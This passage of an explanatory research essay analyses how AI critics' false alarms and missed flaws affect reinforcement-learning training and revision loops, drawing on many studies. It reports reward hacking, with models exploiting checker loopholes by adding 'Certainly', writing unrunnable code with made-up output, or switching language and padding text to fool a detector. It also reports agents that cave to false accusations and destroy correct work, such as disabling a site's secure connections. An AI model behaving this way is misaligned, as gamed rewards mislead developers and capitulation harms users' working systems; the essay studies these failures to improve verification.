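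The two critics from the first section that object to 93.3% of sound work would therefore affect training differently. A model can still learn something from the one with a *d'* of 2, which has a *J* of 0.07, but not from the one with no sensitivity. If half of the model's answers are wrong, the formula gives an advantage gap of 0.37 for the critic with a *d'* of 2 and 2 for a perfect critic, so learning would be about five times slower with the former. But the formula assumes very large groups. With groups of eight, the critic with a *d'* of 2 would reject every answer in about three-quarters of them, and learning would be about eleven times slower.

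But verdicts with a *J* of zero have sometimes produced large gains. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. The Qwen model may already have been trained on the test problems, or a limit on the size of each update may have reinforced a way of reasoning it already tended to use. Either way, an improved score does not prove that the critic's verdicts were informative.

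### The last few errors

*Rate or Fate?* also derives how fast a model improves. If a share *p* of its answers is wrong and *η* is the learning rate, then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

One factor of *p*(1 − *p*) appears because the model learns only from the contrast between right and wrong answers. The other appears because training adjustments to the model barely change a probability near 0 or 1.

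Late in training, when *p* is small, the speed depends on what happens to *σ*. A critic that raises random false alarms keeps rejecting some answers however good the model becomes, so *σ* settles at a fixed value. Without false alarms, rejections become rare and *σ* shrinks, which makes each remaining rejection count for more. Solving the equation for small *p* gives

$$p \approx \frac{\sqrt{FA(1-FA)}}{\eta J t} \ \text{ with false alarms}, \qquad p \approx \frac{4}{\eta^2 J t^2} \ \text{ without}$$

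Training ten times as long cuts the remaining errors a hundredfold if the critic raises no false alarms, but only tenfold if it does. This resembles the base-rate effect, because false alarms increasingly outnumber real errors caught as errors become rare.

The next table shows the time, in units of 1/*η*, that it takes to reduce errors from 1% to 0.1%. The last column uses the same equation but replaces *J*/*σ* with the average gap in groups of eight.

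| Critic | *J* | Very large groups | Groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 1 | 43 | 340 |
| Misses 30% of wrong answers | 0.70 | 52 | 490 |
| Objects to 1% of right answers | 0.99 | 100 | 350 |
| Objects to 30% of right answers | 0.70 | 590 | 660 |

A false-alarm rate of 1% slows training more than a miss rate of 30% when groups are very large, but it has almost no effect in groups of eight. If 1% of the answers in a huge group are wrong and the critic makes no errors, each wrong answer has an advantage of about −10. In a group of eight, a single wrong answer has an advantage of −2.6, however rare wrong answers are. The 1/*t*² result therefore holds only while groups are large enough to contain several wrong answers. In groups of the usual size, a critic that objects to 30% of right answers roughly doubles the training time, compared with the fourteenfold increase in the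 large-group column.

### An experiment in which false alarms did less harm

The same Python experiment included two kinds of verdict with a *J* of 0.3. The first rejected 70% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones, and training with it ended at 16.0% accuracy. The second passed 70% of wrong answers and rejected no correct ones, and training with it ended at 14.6%. *Rate or Fate?* cites this result to support its analysis of late training, but that analysis predicts that the second kind would end with higher accuracy.

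The theory can still explain the result, because these models never reached late training. Even with perfect verdicts, accuracy stayed below 21%. When few answers are right, a critic that rejects most of the right ones passes very few answers overall, so *σ* is small and each pass has a large weight. At 15% accuracy, *J*/*σ* is 1.45 for the critic with false alarms and 0.69 for the critic with misses. The two are equal at 50% accuracy, and above that a model learns faster from the critic with misses.

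The difference is smaller than these figures for the groups of eight in the experiment. If the model solved every problem 15% of the time, the critic with false alarms would reject all eight answers in about 69% of groups, and its lead would shrink from 2.1 times to about 1.2 times. The observed difference is also small, at 1.4 points, or about eight problems out of 594. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that false alarms do less harm than misses while a model is poor at a task, and it provides no evidence about a model that is nearly always right.

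### When a critic misjudges every answer to a problem

These calculations assume that the critic errs independently on each answer. In practice, a critic that misreads a question may misjudge every answer to it. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) analyses this case. Suppose that, for each group, the critic rejects all the right answers with probability *FA* and, independently, passes all the wrong ones with probability *m*.

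- If it makes neither error, the advantages are correct.
- If it makes both, every advantage has the wrong sign.
- If it makes exactly one, all the answers get the same reward and the group teaches nothing.

On average, the correct advantage is multiplied by (1 − *FA*)(1 − *m*) − *FA* × *m*, which simplifies to 1 − *FA* − *m*, or *J*. Swapping *FA* and *m* doesn't change *J*, so false alarms and misses are equally harmful here at every stage of training.

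Models tolerated a good deal of this noise in the experiments. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and reversed all the verdicts in a randomly chosen share of groups. Reversing up to 20% of the groups lowered the score by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two. The uncertainty is larger than these effects: at 20%, the true effect could range from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Random errors on individual answers did more damage. At a rate of 10%, they lowered the best score by 3 to 5 points, although most of those runs used only one or two random seeds.

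Some models tolerate less noise than others. In studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, even though *J* was still 0.4. Many developers add a penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. With this penalty, the theory predicts that final accuracy depends on *J*, so longer training may not make up for a noisy critic.

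### Objections that a model can learn to avoid

A model cannot avoid random false alarms, but a critic's errors often depend on some feature of the answer, such as its format or wording, which the model can learn to add or remove. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested such systematic errors on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a checker that had the right answers, then built in one flaw at a time. The table shows the accuracy of two models on new sums after training. Before training, they scored 20.6% and 16.2%.

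| Flaw in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Passes a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers that lack that mark | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Passes any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
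| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The systematic false alarms mostly delayed learning, while the systematic misses in the table did lasting damage. Under a systematic false alarm, a model earns a reward only if it is right and avoids the feature that triggers the objection. A systematic miss lets it earn the reward without being right. The models rewarded for "Certainly" mostly kept reasoning correctly after adding the word, but they had little incentive to improve. The models rewarded for "python" wrote code they could not run and made up its output.

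Some of the OLMo results were worse than "delay" suggests. After 500 training steps, the model was still 13.5 points behind with random false alarms and 8.9 behind when the checker rejected answers without the formatting mark. It might have caught up with more training, but a developer with a fixed budget would end up with a worse model.

Egashira and colleagues then tried a much more severe false alarm. Their checker rejected every right answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Both models still learned to do the sums, but only after changing how they wrote in ways that got past this spurious objection. Qwen switched to Chinese. OLMo padded its answers with repetitive English words, which fooled the program that detected the language.

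The accuracy scores do not show this harm. A correct sum in Chinese counts as a success in the experiment but is little use to someone who asked in English and cannot read Chinese. Accuracy can therefore recover completely from a systematic false alarm while the answers become worse in other ways.

False alarms can also make a loophole more damaging. OLMo reached 54.3% when the checker passed any answer containing "Certainly". When the checker also rejected answers in English, including those containing "Certainly", OLMo collapsed. Qwen did better with both flaws than with the loophole alone, because switching to Chinese stopped it from writing "Certainly". A developer therefore cannot always predict the combined effect of two flaws from the effect of each alone.

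Real checkers raise systematic false alarms too. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) rewrote correct mathematical answers without changing their meaning and gave them to four checking programs. The programs accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. In one program, spaces, line breaks and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures, and a full stop at the end of an answer could alone cause a rejection. A model trained with that program could learn to leave out the full stop, which would do little harm.

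A language model acting as critic could teach more intrusive habits. If the critic treats unproven statements as wrong, as the critics in the restaurant experiment did, a model could avoid objections by justifying every statement at length. If the critic invents the same requirement each time, the model will probably learn to meet it. Flaws that the critic hallucinates through misreading are harder to avoid, so they may act more like random noise and mainly slow learning.

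#### Misses in real training runs

Evidence from critics with naturally occurring errors also supports OpenAI's preference for false alarms over misses. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that tended to pass answers beginning with a phrase that usually introduces reasoning. In a model trained with this judge, 94% of outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". With another judge, training collapsed in five of ten runs on mathematics problems, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers.

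Plesner and colleagues compared two language models as judges of code. Both rarely rejected correct code, but the smaller one passed more bad code. Training with the larger judge reached a top score of 87.1%, close to the 90.0% from running the tests. With the smaller judge, the score peaked at 70.4% and then fell while the judge's rewards kept rising. The comparison used only one run per judge, and the judges differed in more than how often they passed bad code.

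Some misses are less dangerous. In another study in the survey, faulty tests that passed wrong programs raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2 points. The model had apparently not learned how to trigger the errors. Misses do the most harm when a model can trigger them reliably without producing the right answer.

### False alarms on hard problems

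False-alarm rates can vary widely with problem difficulty, which an average hides. In *Variation in Verification*, the verifiers rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest. They often checked an answer by solving the problem themselves and comparing the results, but on hard problems their own solutions were often wrong. An analysis of their written reasoning found such mistakes in 39% of the false alarms on hard problems.

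This pattern is particularly bad for training because right answers to hard problems are rare. Suppose a model solves a problem 10% of the time and writes a group of eight answers. The chance that at least one is right is 57%. If the critic rejects 49% of right answers and all wrong ones, the chance that at least one passes is 34%. The model learns nothing from the other 66% of groups, even though many of them contain a right answer.

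The verifiers did worse than chance on the hardest questions about reasoning in ordinary language, so their average *J* on those questions was negative. According to the theory, training on those questions with the verdicts as the reward would make the model worse, even if the critic's *J* over the whole set was positive. This is only a prediction, because nobody trained a model on these verdicts.

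In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a second checker corrects false alarms. They first found that 38.5% of the 226,000 answers that a widely used rule-based program had rejected were correct. Many of these false alarms occurred because an answer used words where the answer key used symbols, or the reverse. Early in training, the program rejected every answer in about 50% of the groups of answers. When language models rechecked the answers, only 35% of groups had no right answer.

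Xu and colleagues then trained a small language model to recheck each rejected answer. The table compares the accuracy of two models trained with and without this second check.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, without | Qwen2.5-7B, with | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, without | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
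| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

Repairing the false alarms raised the two models' average accuracy by 2.6 and 2.8 points. Most of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, a test Xu and colleagues built from problems whose answers are hard to check. Averaged over the other three tests, the first model gained only 0.2 points and the second 1.6. Xu and colleagues also chose training problems known to cause false alarms, so the benefit would probably be smaller on ordinary problems. The result is still good evidence that false alarms in a real checker can lower final accuracy as well as slow training.

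### Whether nitpicking teaches caution

These experiments used sums, mathematics, multiple-choice questions or short programs, and measured whether the answers were right. None measured whether a critic's nitpicks make a model hedge, pad its answers or become too cautious. The training outcomes that Gupta and Joshi tabulate also mostly concern accuracy and models exploiting faulty checks. OpenAI's warning about cautious and stylised output is therefore a plausible prediction, not directly tested here.

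The theory does suggest how it could happen. In GRPO, the pressure on any feature of an answer is roughly the share of answers with that feature, times the share without it, times the difference in average advantage between the two groups. Suppose a critic catches every wrong answer, but also objects to 30% of right answers without a caveat and 10% of right answers with one. If half of the model's answers contain a caveat and 1% are wrong, the pressure to add caveats is about six times as strong as the pressure to correct the remaining errors. The critic penalises a wrong answer much more heavily than a missing caveat, but half of the answers lack a caveat and only 1% are wrong.

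So the influence of systematic nitpicks should grow as a model improves. Early in training, differences in reward come mostly from whether answers are right or wrong, but later most of the remaining differences may come from the critic's preferences about style. The calculation treats caveats and errors as separate, although a model that is unsure of its answer has good reason to include a caveat.

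A direct test would train copies of one model with critics that catch equally many errors and raise equally many false alarms. One critic would raise false alarms at random, and another mainly against answers without caveats. Researchers could then compare how often the trained models hedge on questions they reliably answer correctly. They would also need people to judge whether the caveats were useful, because a model that starts out overconfident might improve by adding some.

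## What happens when correct work is revised to answer a false objection

In many AI systems, the critic's objections go straight back to the model that wrote the work. The model revises its draft, the critic reads the new version, and the cycle repeats until the critic has no more objections. A false alarm in this loop makes the model change something that was already right.

### What ends the loop

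Let *b* be the chance that a revision breaks a sound draft when the writer is answering a false objection. In each round, a sound draft passes with probability 1 − *FA*, breaks with probability *b* × *FA*, or goes round again unharmed. If rounds are independent, the chance that it passes before it breaks is

$$\frac{1-FA}{(1-FA) + b \times FA}$$

The table assumes that one such revision in ten does damage.

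| False-alarm rate | Average reviews until a pass, if nothing breaks | Chance of passing unbroken |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 | 99% |
| 30% | 1.4 | 96% |
| 60% | 2.5 | 87% |
| 93.3% | 15 | 42% |
| 100% | Never passes | 0% |

A loop that revises a draft until the critic approves it works well with a moderate false-alarm rate, because most sound drafts pass within a round or two. It works poorly if the critic nearly always objects, and never stops if the critic always does. Some designers deliberately use a critic that always objects. The system in *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) asks for exactly three flaws in every draft, to prevent an empty review. Because even a perfect draft gets three objections, the system revises once and stops.

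When a critic always finds something wrong, the stopping rule determines which draft the system returns. The usual rule is a maximum number of rounds, according to *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026). When the system reaches that limit, it returns its latest draft, even if an earlier one was better. *AstroReview* (2025) describes a system for reviewing telescope proposals that instead checks whether the text and the reviewer's scores have stopped changing. Its developers had noticed the reviewer repeating essentially the same comments while the writer made superficial edits.

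Another option is to ignore objections below some level of severity. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025), a verifier sorts its objections into critical errors and gaps in justification. The system gives up on a solution only if critical errors or major gaps persist. This threshold matters because the verifier sometimes reported "gaps" that no mathematician would count. When the writer disagrees with an objection, the instructions encourage it to clarify the passage, which is a fairly safe way to answer a false alarm.

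With this system, each of three models solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The same models scored between 21% and 38% when they picked the best of 32 attempts. The verifier probably accounts for much of the gain, but not all of it, since the solutions also improved noticeably in a self-revision step before the verifier checked them.

### The arithmetic of repeated checks

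Huang and Yang accept a solution only if it passes all five checks. DeepSeekMath-V2, a mathematics model, requires a proof to pass 64. If each check objects independently with probability *q*, an answer passes all *n* checks with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*.

| Chance that one check objects | Passes 5 checks | Passes 64 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 53% |
| 5% | 77% | 4% |
| 10% | 59% | 0.1% |
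| 50% | 3% | Practically never |

For a perfect answer, the first column is the false-alarm rate. Even at 1%, 64 checks would reject almost half of all perfect answers, and at 5% they would reject nearly all of them. For a flawed answer, the same column is the hit rate. Running many checks is appealing because a flaw that a single check catches only 10% of the time gets past all 64 about once in 850 attempts.

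A single objection from many checks is therefore weak evidence of a flaw. If each of 64 checks has a 1% chance of objecting to a sound answer and a 10% chance of catching a flaw, at least one will object to 47% of sound answers and 99.9% of flawed ones. Getting at least one objection therefore only about doubles the odds of a flaw. Getting exactly one is evidence that the answer is sound, since this happens to 34% of sound answers but only 0.8% of flawed ones, which usually draw several objections. But these figures ignore the content of the objection. If the one check that objects supplies an input that crashes the program, the program is flawed even though the other 63 checks approved it.

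These figures change a great deal if the checks make the same mistakes. Suppose the false-alarm rate averages 5%, but is 0.1% for nine sound answers in ten and 49% for the tenth. Then 84% of sound answers pass all 64 checks, instead of the 4% that would pass if the checks erred independently. The answers with the 49% rate almost never pass, however often the writer resubmits them. Shared mistakes also make repeated checks less useful against real flaws. If the critic never detects one flaw in ten, a tenth of flawed answers will pass any number of checks.

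Copies of one model are likely to share some mistakes, and they become even less independent if they can read each other's verdicts. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that judges abandoned many correct verdicts after seeing a single verdict from an earlier judge. This happened with every model and on all five datasets in the study, even though the judges could investigate the work themselves. Often a judge gathered the right evidence, stated the right conclusion and then gave the verdict it had been shown.

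*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) describes a similar problem in a system where a second model checks a code reviewer's comments. In one case, the reviewer reported a real bug and a few speculative ones. The second model agreed with them all and added another speculative one, and a judge marked three of the five resulting comments as fabricated. In another, the second model found a real bug the reviewer had missed, then withdrew the point when the reviewer argued back without citing any code.

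The arrangement still helped with writing code. On 105 programming tasks, 87% of solutions passed the tests, compared with 77% without review and 77% with one review followed by one revision.

### How often models abandon correct answers

The damage rate *b* of 10% in the first table was invented. Measured rates range from almost zero to nearly 100%, depending on the model and the content of the objection.

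Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave an early warning in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked models to answer a question, review the answer for problems, and then answer again. The table shows the accuracy of the first and second answers on school mathematics (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA).

| Model and test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | Stopping once the answer is right |
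|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |

For the last column, the researchers used the answer key to stop the revisions as soon as the answer was right. The models could evidently fix some wrong answers, but without the key they changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. (Some of the gain in that column is luck, because a model that keeps trying until its multiple-choice answer is right can succeed by guessing.) Even when a neutral prompt told GPT-4 Turbo that its answer could be either correct or incorrect, its accuracy in mathematics fell from 91.5% to 88.0% after one round.

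If a round of criticism spoils a share *b* of right answers and repairs a share *r* of wrong ones, it raises accuracy only when the share of answers that are wrong, *p*, satisfies

$$p > \frac{b}{b+r}$$

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports how two small models responded to pushback on both right and wrong answers. The models abandoned 42% and 43% of their right answers and corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. Challenging every answer would therefore make these models more accurate only if more than about three-quarters of their original answers were wrong.

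#### A bare challenge or a critique of the reasoning

*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, February 2026) suggests that vague doubt does more harm than specific criticism. Chang and Geng asked models questions about cause and effect, then challenged their correct answers. GPT-5.2 abandoned 20% of its correct answers when asked "Are you sure?" and 8% when given critiques of its reasoning. Four of the other five models never abandoned a correct answer under either challenge, and GPT-4 Turbo seldom did.

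The 20% is four answers out of 20, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. The 8% must come from a different sample, because 8% of 20 is not a whole number.

In April, Chang and Geng ran a larger test on GPT-5.2, with about 49 correct answers in each condition:

| What GPT-5.2 received | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 0% |
| A critique of its reasoning | 0% |
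| A statement that its answer was incorrect | 30% |
| A critique and a statement that it was incorrect | 14% or 27%, depending on the critique |

Chance would rarely produce a gap as large as 4 out of 20 versus 0 out of 49, so something else probably changed. GPT-5.2 also failed about 99% of the questions in April, compared with 4% in February. Chang and Geng suspect a change in OpenAI's service, which makes the two runs hard to compare. Within the April run, however, GPT-5.2 clearly gave up correct answers mainly when someone told it that it was wrong, and GPT-4 Turbo showed a similar pattern. A critic that opens with the verdict "incorrect" may therefore do more damage than one that only lists its concerns.

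Larger studies show that a persuasive argument can make a model abandon a correct answer even without any such statement. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 2,052 multiple-choice questions with their reasoning modes switched off. After answering correctly, each model read a coherent argument for a wrong option. Qwen3.5-35B abandoned the smallest share of its correct answers, 17.5%, and Llama-3.1-8B the largest, 97.3%. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%, rising to 30.4% when the prompt attributed the argument to GPT-5.1 itself. This is worrying for loops in which one model both writes and criticises, though such loops need not tell the writer where the criticism came from.

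A model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on this test, because every first answer was right. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, also challenged wrong answers. In their arithmetic questions, models tracked two counters through a short program. After a mildly worded doubt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 65 percentage points more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one. Under most of the challenges it redid the calculation, and at least 85% of the replies with visible working ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave in without any visible working. When a user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, Haiku was about 17 points more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. For a model like Sonnet, a false objection to a checkable answer often leads only to some extra computation.

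#### When an agent cannot check the accusation

The most realistic large study tests agents, which are models that act on files and running services. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents 365 tasks in which an agent has finished some work correctly and a later message falsely blames that work for a problem. The agent can see evidence in favour of the work but cannot access the facts that would settle the matter. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for those facts.

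Across 14 models, the rate at which agents damaged the correct work ranged from 12.5% of runs for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. It was 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate setting for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that the site needed the setting and that no replacement certificate existed, then deleted the setting and disabled the site's secure connections.

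Even when the agent cited the evidence before changing anything, Sonnet 5 damaged the work in 8% of runs and MiniMax-M2.7 in 19%. Requiring agents to have new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work cut the damage rate from 42% to 13% in tests with two of the models. But every accusation in the study was false, so these tests cannot show whether the rule also makes agents ignore accurate ones.

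These rates come from a deliberately hard case. A coding agent can often run the program to see whether the critic is right, but these agents could not.

### ProofCouncil

*ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) applies a revision loop to research mathematics, where checking an objection may be as hard as writing the proof. One copy of GPT-5.5 Pro writes a proof and another criticises it. The writer can also consult a panel of other models and a separate agent for heavy computation. The team entered the system in FirstProof, a contest with ten problems that had no published solutions.

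The critic remembers earlier drafts, but the system replaces it with a fresh one every three rounds. If a critic with memory accepts a proof, a fresh critic checks it too. The loop ends when the fresh critic also accepts the proof, or when the loop reaches its limit on rounds, money or time.

On Problem 3, the critic rejected the proof at every stage, but the contest's referees judged it correct up to minor revisions. The critic did not necessarily hallucinate flaws. Its instructions told it to look for "any" issue that could affect validity and to accept only a complete proof with no gaps, which is stricter than requiring correctness up to minor revisions. The instructions also required it to reject papers that broke the contest's layout rules. The proof reached the referees only because the system submitted it without the critic's approval.

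Problem 10 shows the opposite error. Critics that had seen earlier drafts accepted the proof in seven rounds, but fresh critics rejected it every time, and the referees agreed that it was incomplete. A critic that remembers its previous complaints may focus on whether the writer has addressed them and miss other flaws.

A long loop also gives a flawed proof more chances to be accepted. If a critic misses a flaw 5% of the time and the loop stops at the first approval, the proof has a 64% chance of acceptance within 20 rounds. Requiring approval from a second, independent critic with the same miss rate cuts this to about 5%. The second critic does not help if it misses the same flaws as the first. This may have happened on Problem 8, where a critic accepted a wrong proof that relied on an assertion its references did not support.

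Schmitt and colleagues report that the critic helped keep out incorrect solutions on almost all the problems. Excluding one problem where technical errors prevented a submission, ProofCouncil solved six of nine, while a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro solved four. ProofCouncil cost about $350 per problem and the single query $12, so the two additional solutions cost roughly $1,500 each. That may be a good price for a research result, but we can't tell from the contest how much of the improvement came from the critic. The panel of other models, for example, contributed useful ideas on three of the problems ProofCouncil worked on, including Problem 3.

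In earlier trials on open problems from mathematicians, the loop between writer and critic often kept patching one issue without getting closer to a full proof. Of the 21 outputs the mathematicians reviewed, five were complete solutions, and none that claimed to solve the stated problem was mathematically false. But two solved an easier problem than the mathematician had meant, and the critic did not object because it had interpreted the problem the same way as the writer.

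## Reducing false alarms without missing more flaws

Some methods reduce false alarms only by raising the critic's threshold for reporting a flaw, so the critic also misses more real flaws. Others make the critic better at telling flawed work from sound work, which can reduce both false alarms and missed flaws.

### Methods that move the threshold

Penalties are the most direct way to move a threshold. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a model called Arbiter to judge competition programs and compared two otherwise matched training runs. In one of them, they subtracted 0.5 from the reward whenever the model accepted a faulty program. (They call this a false-positive penalty, but in the terms used here it punishes misses.) Their published rates imply these counts:

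| | No penalty | Penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs accepted | 48 of 600 | 31 of 600 |
| Correct programs rejected | 59 of 300 | 93 of 300 |

The penalty for misses prevented 17 of them but caused 34 more false alarms. Sensitivity did not improve, and on the harder problems *d'* fell from about 2.0 to 1.8. Deng and colleagues left the penalty out of their final model. A penalty for false alarms would presumably reduce them but increase misses.

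A critic also needs a way to report that it found nothing. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model to list flaws in high-scoring answers and adds that "An empty list is a valid answer." Such a line is easy to add, and it should help if the prompt would otherwise demand three flaws. But permission alone is a weak remedy. The code reviewers in Jin and Chen's experiment could always answer that a program met its requirement, and GPT-4o still rejected 73% of the correct HumanEval programs under the longest prompt.

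A severity floor makes the critic ignore flaws below some level of importance. Unlike a demand for more certainty, it removes nitpicks even when the critic is sure of them. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, use one in OSVerify, a system that checks mathematical solutions. A model labels each claimed error as not real, minor or substantial, and only a substantial error can lead to rejection. They tested the floor only as part of the whole system, so its separate effect is unknown. They also note that an error nobody minds in a proof sketch could cause a serious accident in production, so the right floor depends on how people will use the work. *SWR-Bench* (2025), a test of AI code reviewers, recommends separating comments by severity, which would let each reader choose a floor.

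A severity floor works badly if the critic exaggerates how serious flaws are. The reports to curl often described real but ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities, so a floor would have let them through. Having a second model or a person judge severity is therefore safer.

Mixing sound items into the training data also moves a critic's threshold for reporting a flaw. Balanced data stopped the critic that Yang and colleagues trained for *Critique to Verify* from drifting towards calling every solution wrong. Deng and colleagues saw a similar drift when they rewarded Arbiter only for its verdicts on a set of programs, 85% of which were faulty. Guessing "faulty" every time would have been right 85% of the time without any investigation. The training reward rose, but accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56% and 58%, and the average number of tool calls per program fell from 4.9 to below one.

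### Listing the requirements first

Some prompt changes reduce false alarms, but nobody yet knows whether they improve sensitivity. Jin and Chen (2025) tried a two-phase prompt. The model first lists everything the description requires of the program, including how it should handle unusual inputs. It then marks each requirement as satisfied or not before giving a verdict. The table compares the false-alarm rates from this prompt with those from a prompt that asks only for a verdict.

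| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48% → 28% | 36% → 52% | 38% → 30% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% → 32% | 34% → 31% | 28% → 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% → 17% | 43% → 34% | 20% → 23% |

False alarms fell in seven of the nine comparisons. The exceptions were Claude on QuixBugs, where the increase was a single program in a set of only 40, and GPT-4o on MBPP, where the increase was large. One possible explanation is that a list gives the model more chances to raise a false objection.

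The prompt is easy to try, but every program in this study was correct, so a team should first run it on some buggy programs too.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 stopped rewarding invented flaws

Earlier sections described several ways to improve sensitivity, such as labelling the evidence, having people edit a critic's claims, and letting the critic read and run the whole code base. Another is to check each objection before acting on it.

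Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used this idea in training. They work at the Chinese company DeepSeek and wanted a model, the verifier, that could judge mathematical proofs without a reference solution. The verifier describes any problems it finds and gives the proof a score:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof with sound logic but minor errors or omitted details
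- 0 for a proof with fatal errors or critical gaps

Mathematicians had scored the training proofs on the same scale. If the verifier followed the required format, its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and theirs. The verifier could therefore earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score, even if it invented the problems it used to justify that score.

To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge the verifier's analysis instead of the proof. It learned from analyses that experts had rated. Its instructions give an analysis 0 if every reported problem is unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. An analysis rates 1 if all of its objections are sound, its wording is accurate and its score fits the problems it found. This rating then multiplied the verifier's reward:

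$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

Take a proof that the experts scored 0.5 because of one minor error:

| The verifier's analysis | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Scores it 0.5 and reports the real error | 1 | 1 |
| Scores it 0.5 and reports the real error and an invented one | 1 | 0.5 |
| Scores it 0.5 and reports only an invented error | 1 | 0 |
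| Scores it 1 and reports no errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When a verifier suspects a minor error but cannot find it, the new reward is higher for passing the proof than for making up an error, which was the best strategy under the old reward.

On proofs held back from training, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. This suggests that the verifier learned to tell real problems from imaginary ones, rather than just to report fewer problems. But accuracy could also have stayed the same because false alarms fell while misses rose. The 0.96 also came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to earn high ratings from that model. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect what the meta-verifier rates highly rather than better analysis. Expert ratings of analyses from before and after the change would be much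 better evidence.

The meta-verifier is also designed to ignore misses. Its instructions are to accept an analysis that reports no errors, even if the proof has obvious ones, so only the score reward discourages the verifier from missing flaws. Other systems use meta-verifiers that check for both misses and false alarms. *ScalePRM* (2025) prompts its meta-verifier to find wrong steps that the verifier accepted and sound steps that it rejected. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) gives its meta-verifier a list of the known errors in each proof to compare against, which requires someone to have found them already.

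#### Labelling new proofs automatically

DeepSeek used the verifier's scores to train a model that writes proofs. As that model improved, its mistakes became harder for people to find and label. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the labelling:

1. The verifier analyses each proof *n* times.
2. The meta-verifier judges each analysis that reports a problem *m* times, and the majority decides whether the analysis is valid.
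3. If at least *k* of the analyses that gave the lowest score are valid, the proof receives that score.
4. If no analysis contains a valid objection, the proof receives a 1.
5. The researchers discard any other proof or send it to experts.

Suppose the verifier analyses each proof eight times. Each analysis has a 10% chance of inventing a flaw in a sound proof and a 30% chance of finding the real flaw in a flawed one. The meta-verifier approves 10% of invented flaws and 95% of real ones, and one valid objection is enough. If all these judgements are independent, the results are:

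| | Sound proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Any objection counts | 57% | 94% |
| Only valid objections count | 8% | 93% |

The second step removes nearly all the false alarms because the meta-verifier approves real flaws much more often than invented ones. If it approved half of each, it would only raise the threshold for reporting a flaw, and the system would miss more real ones.

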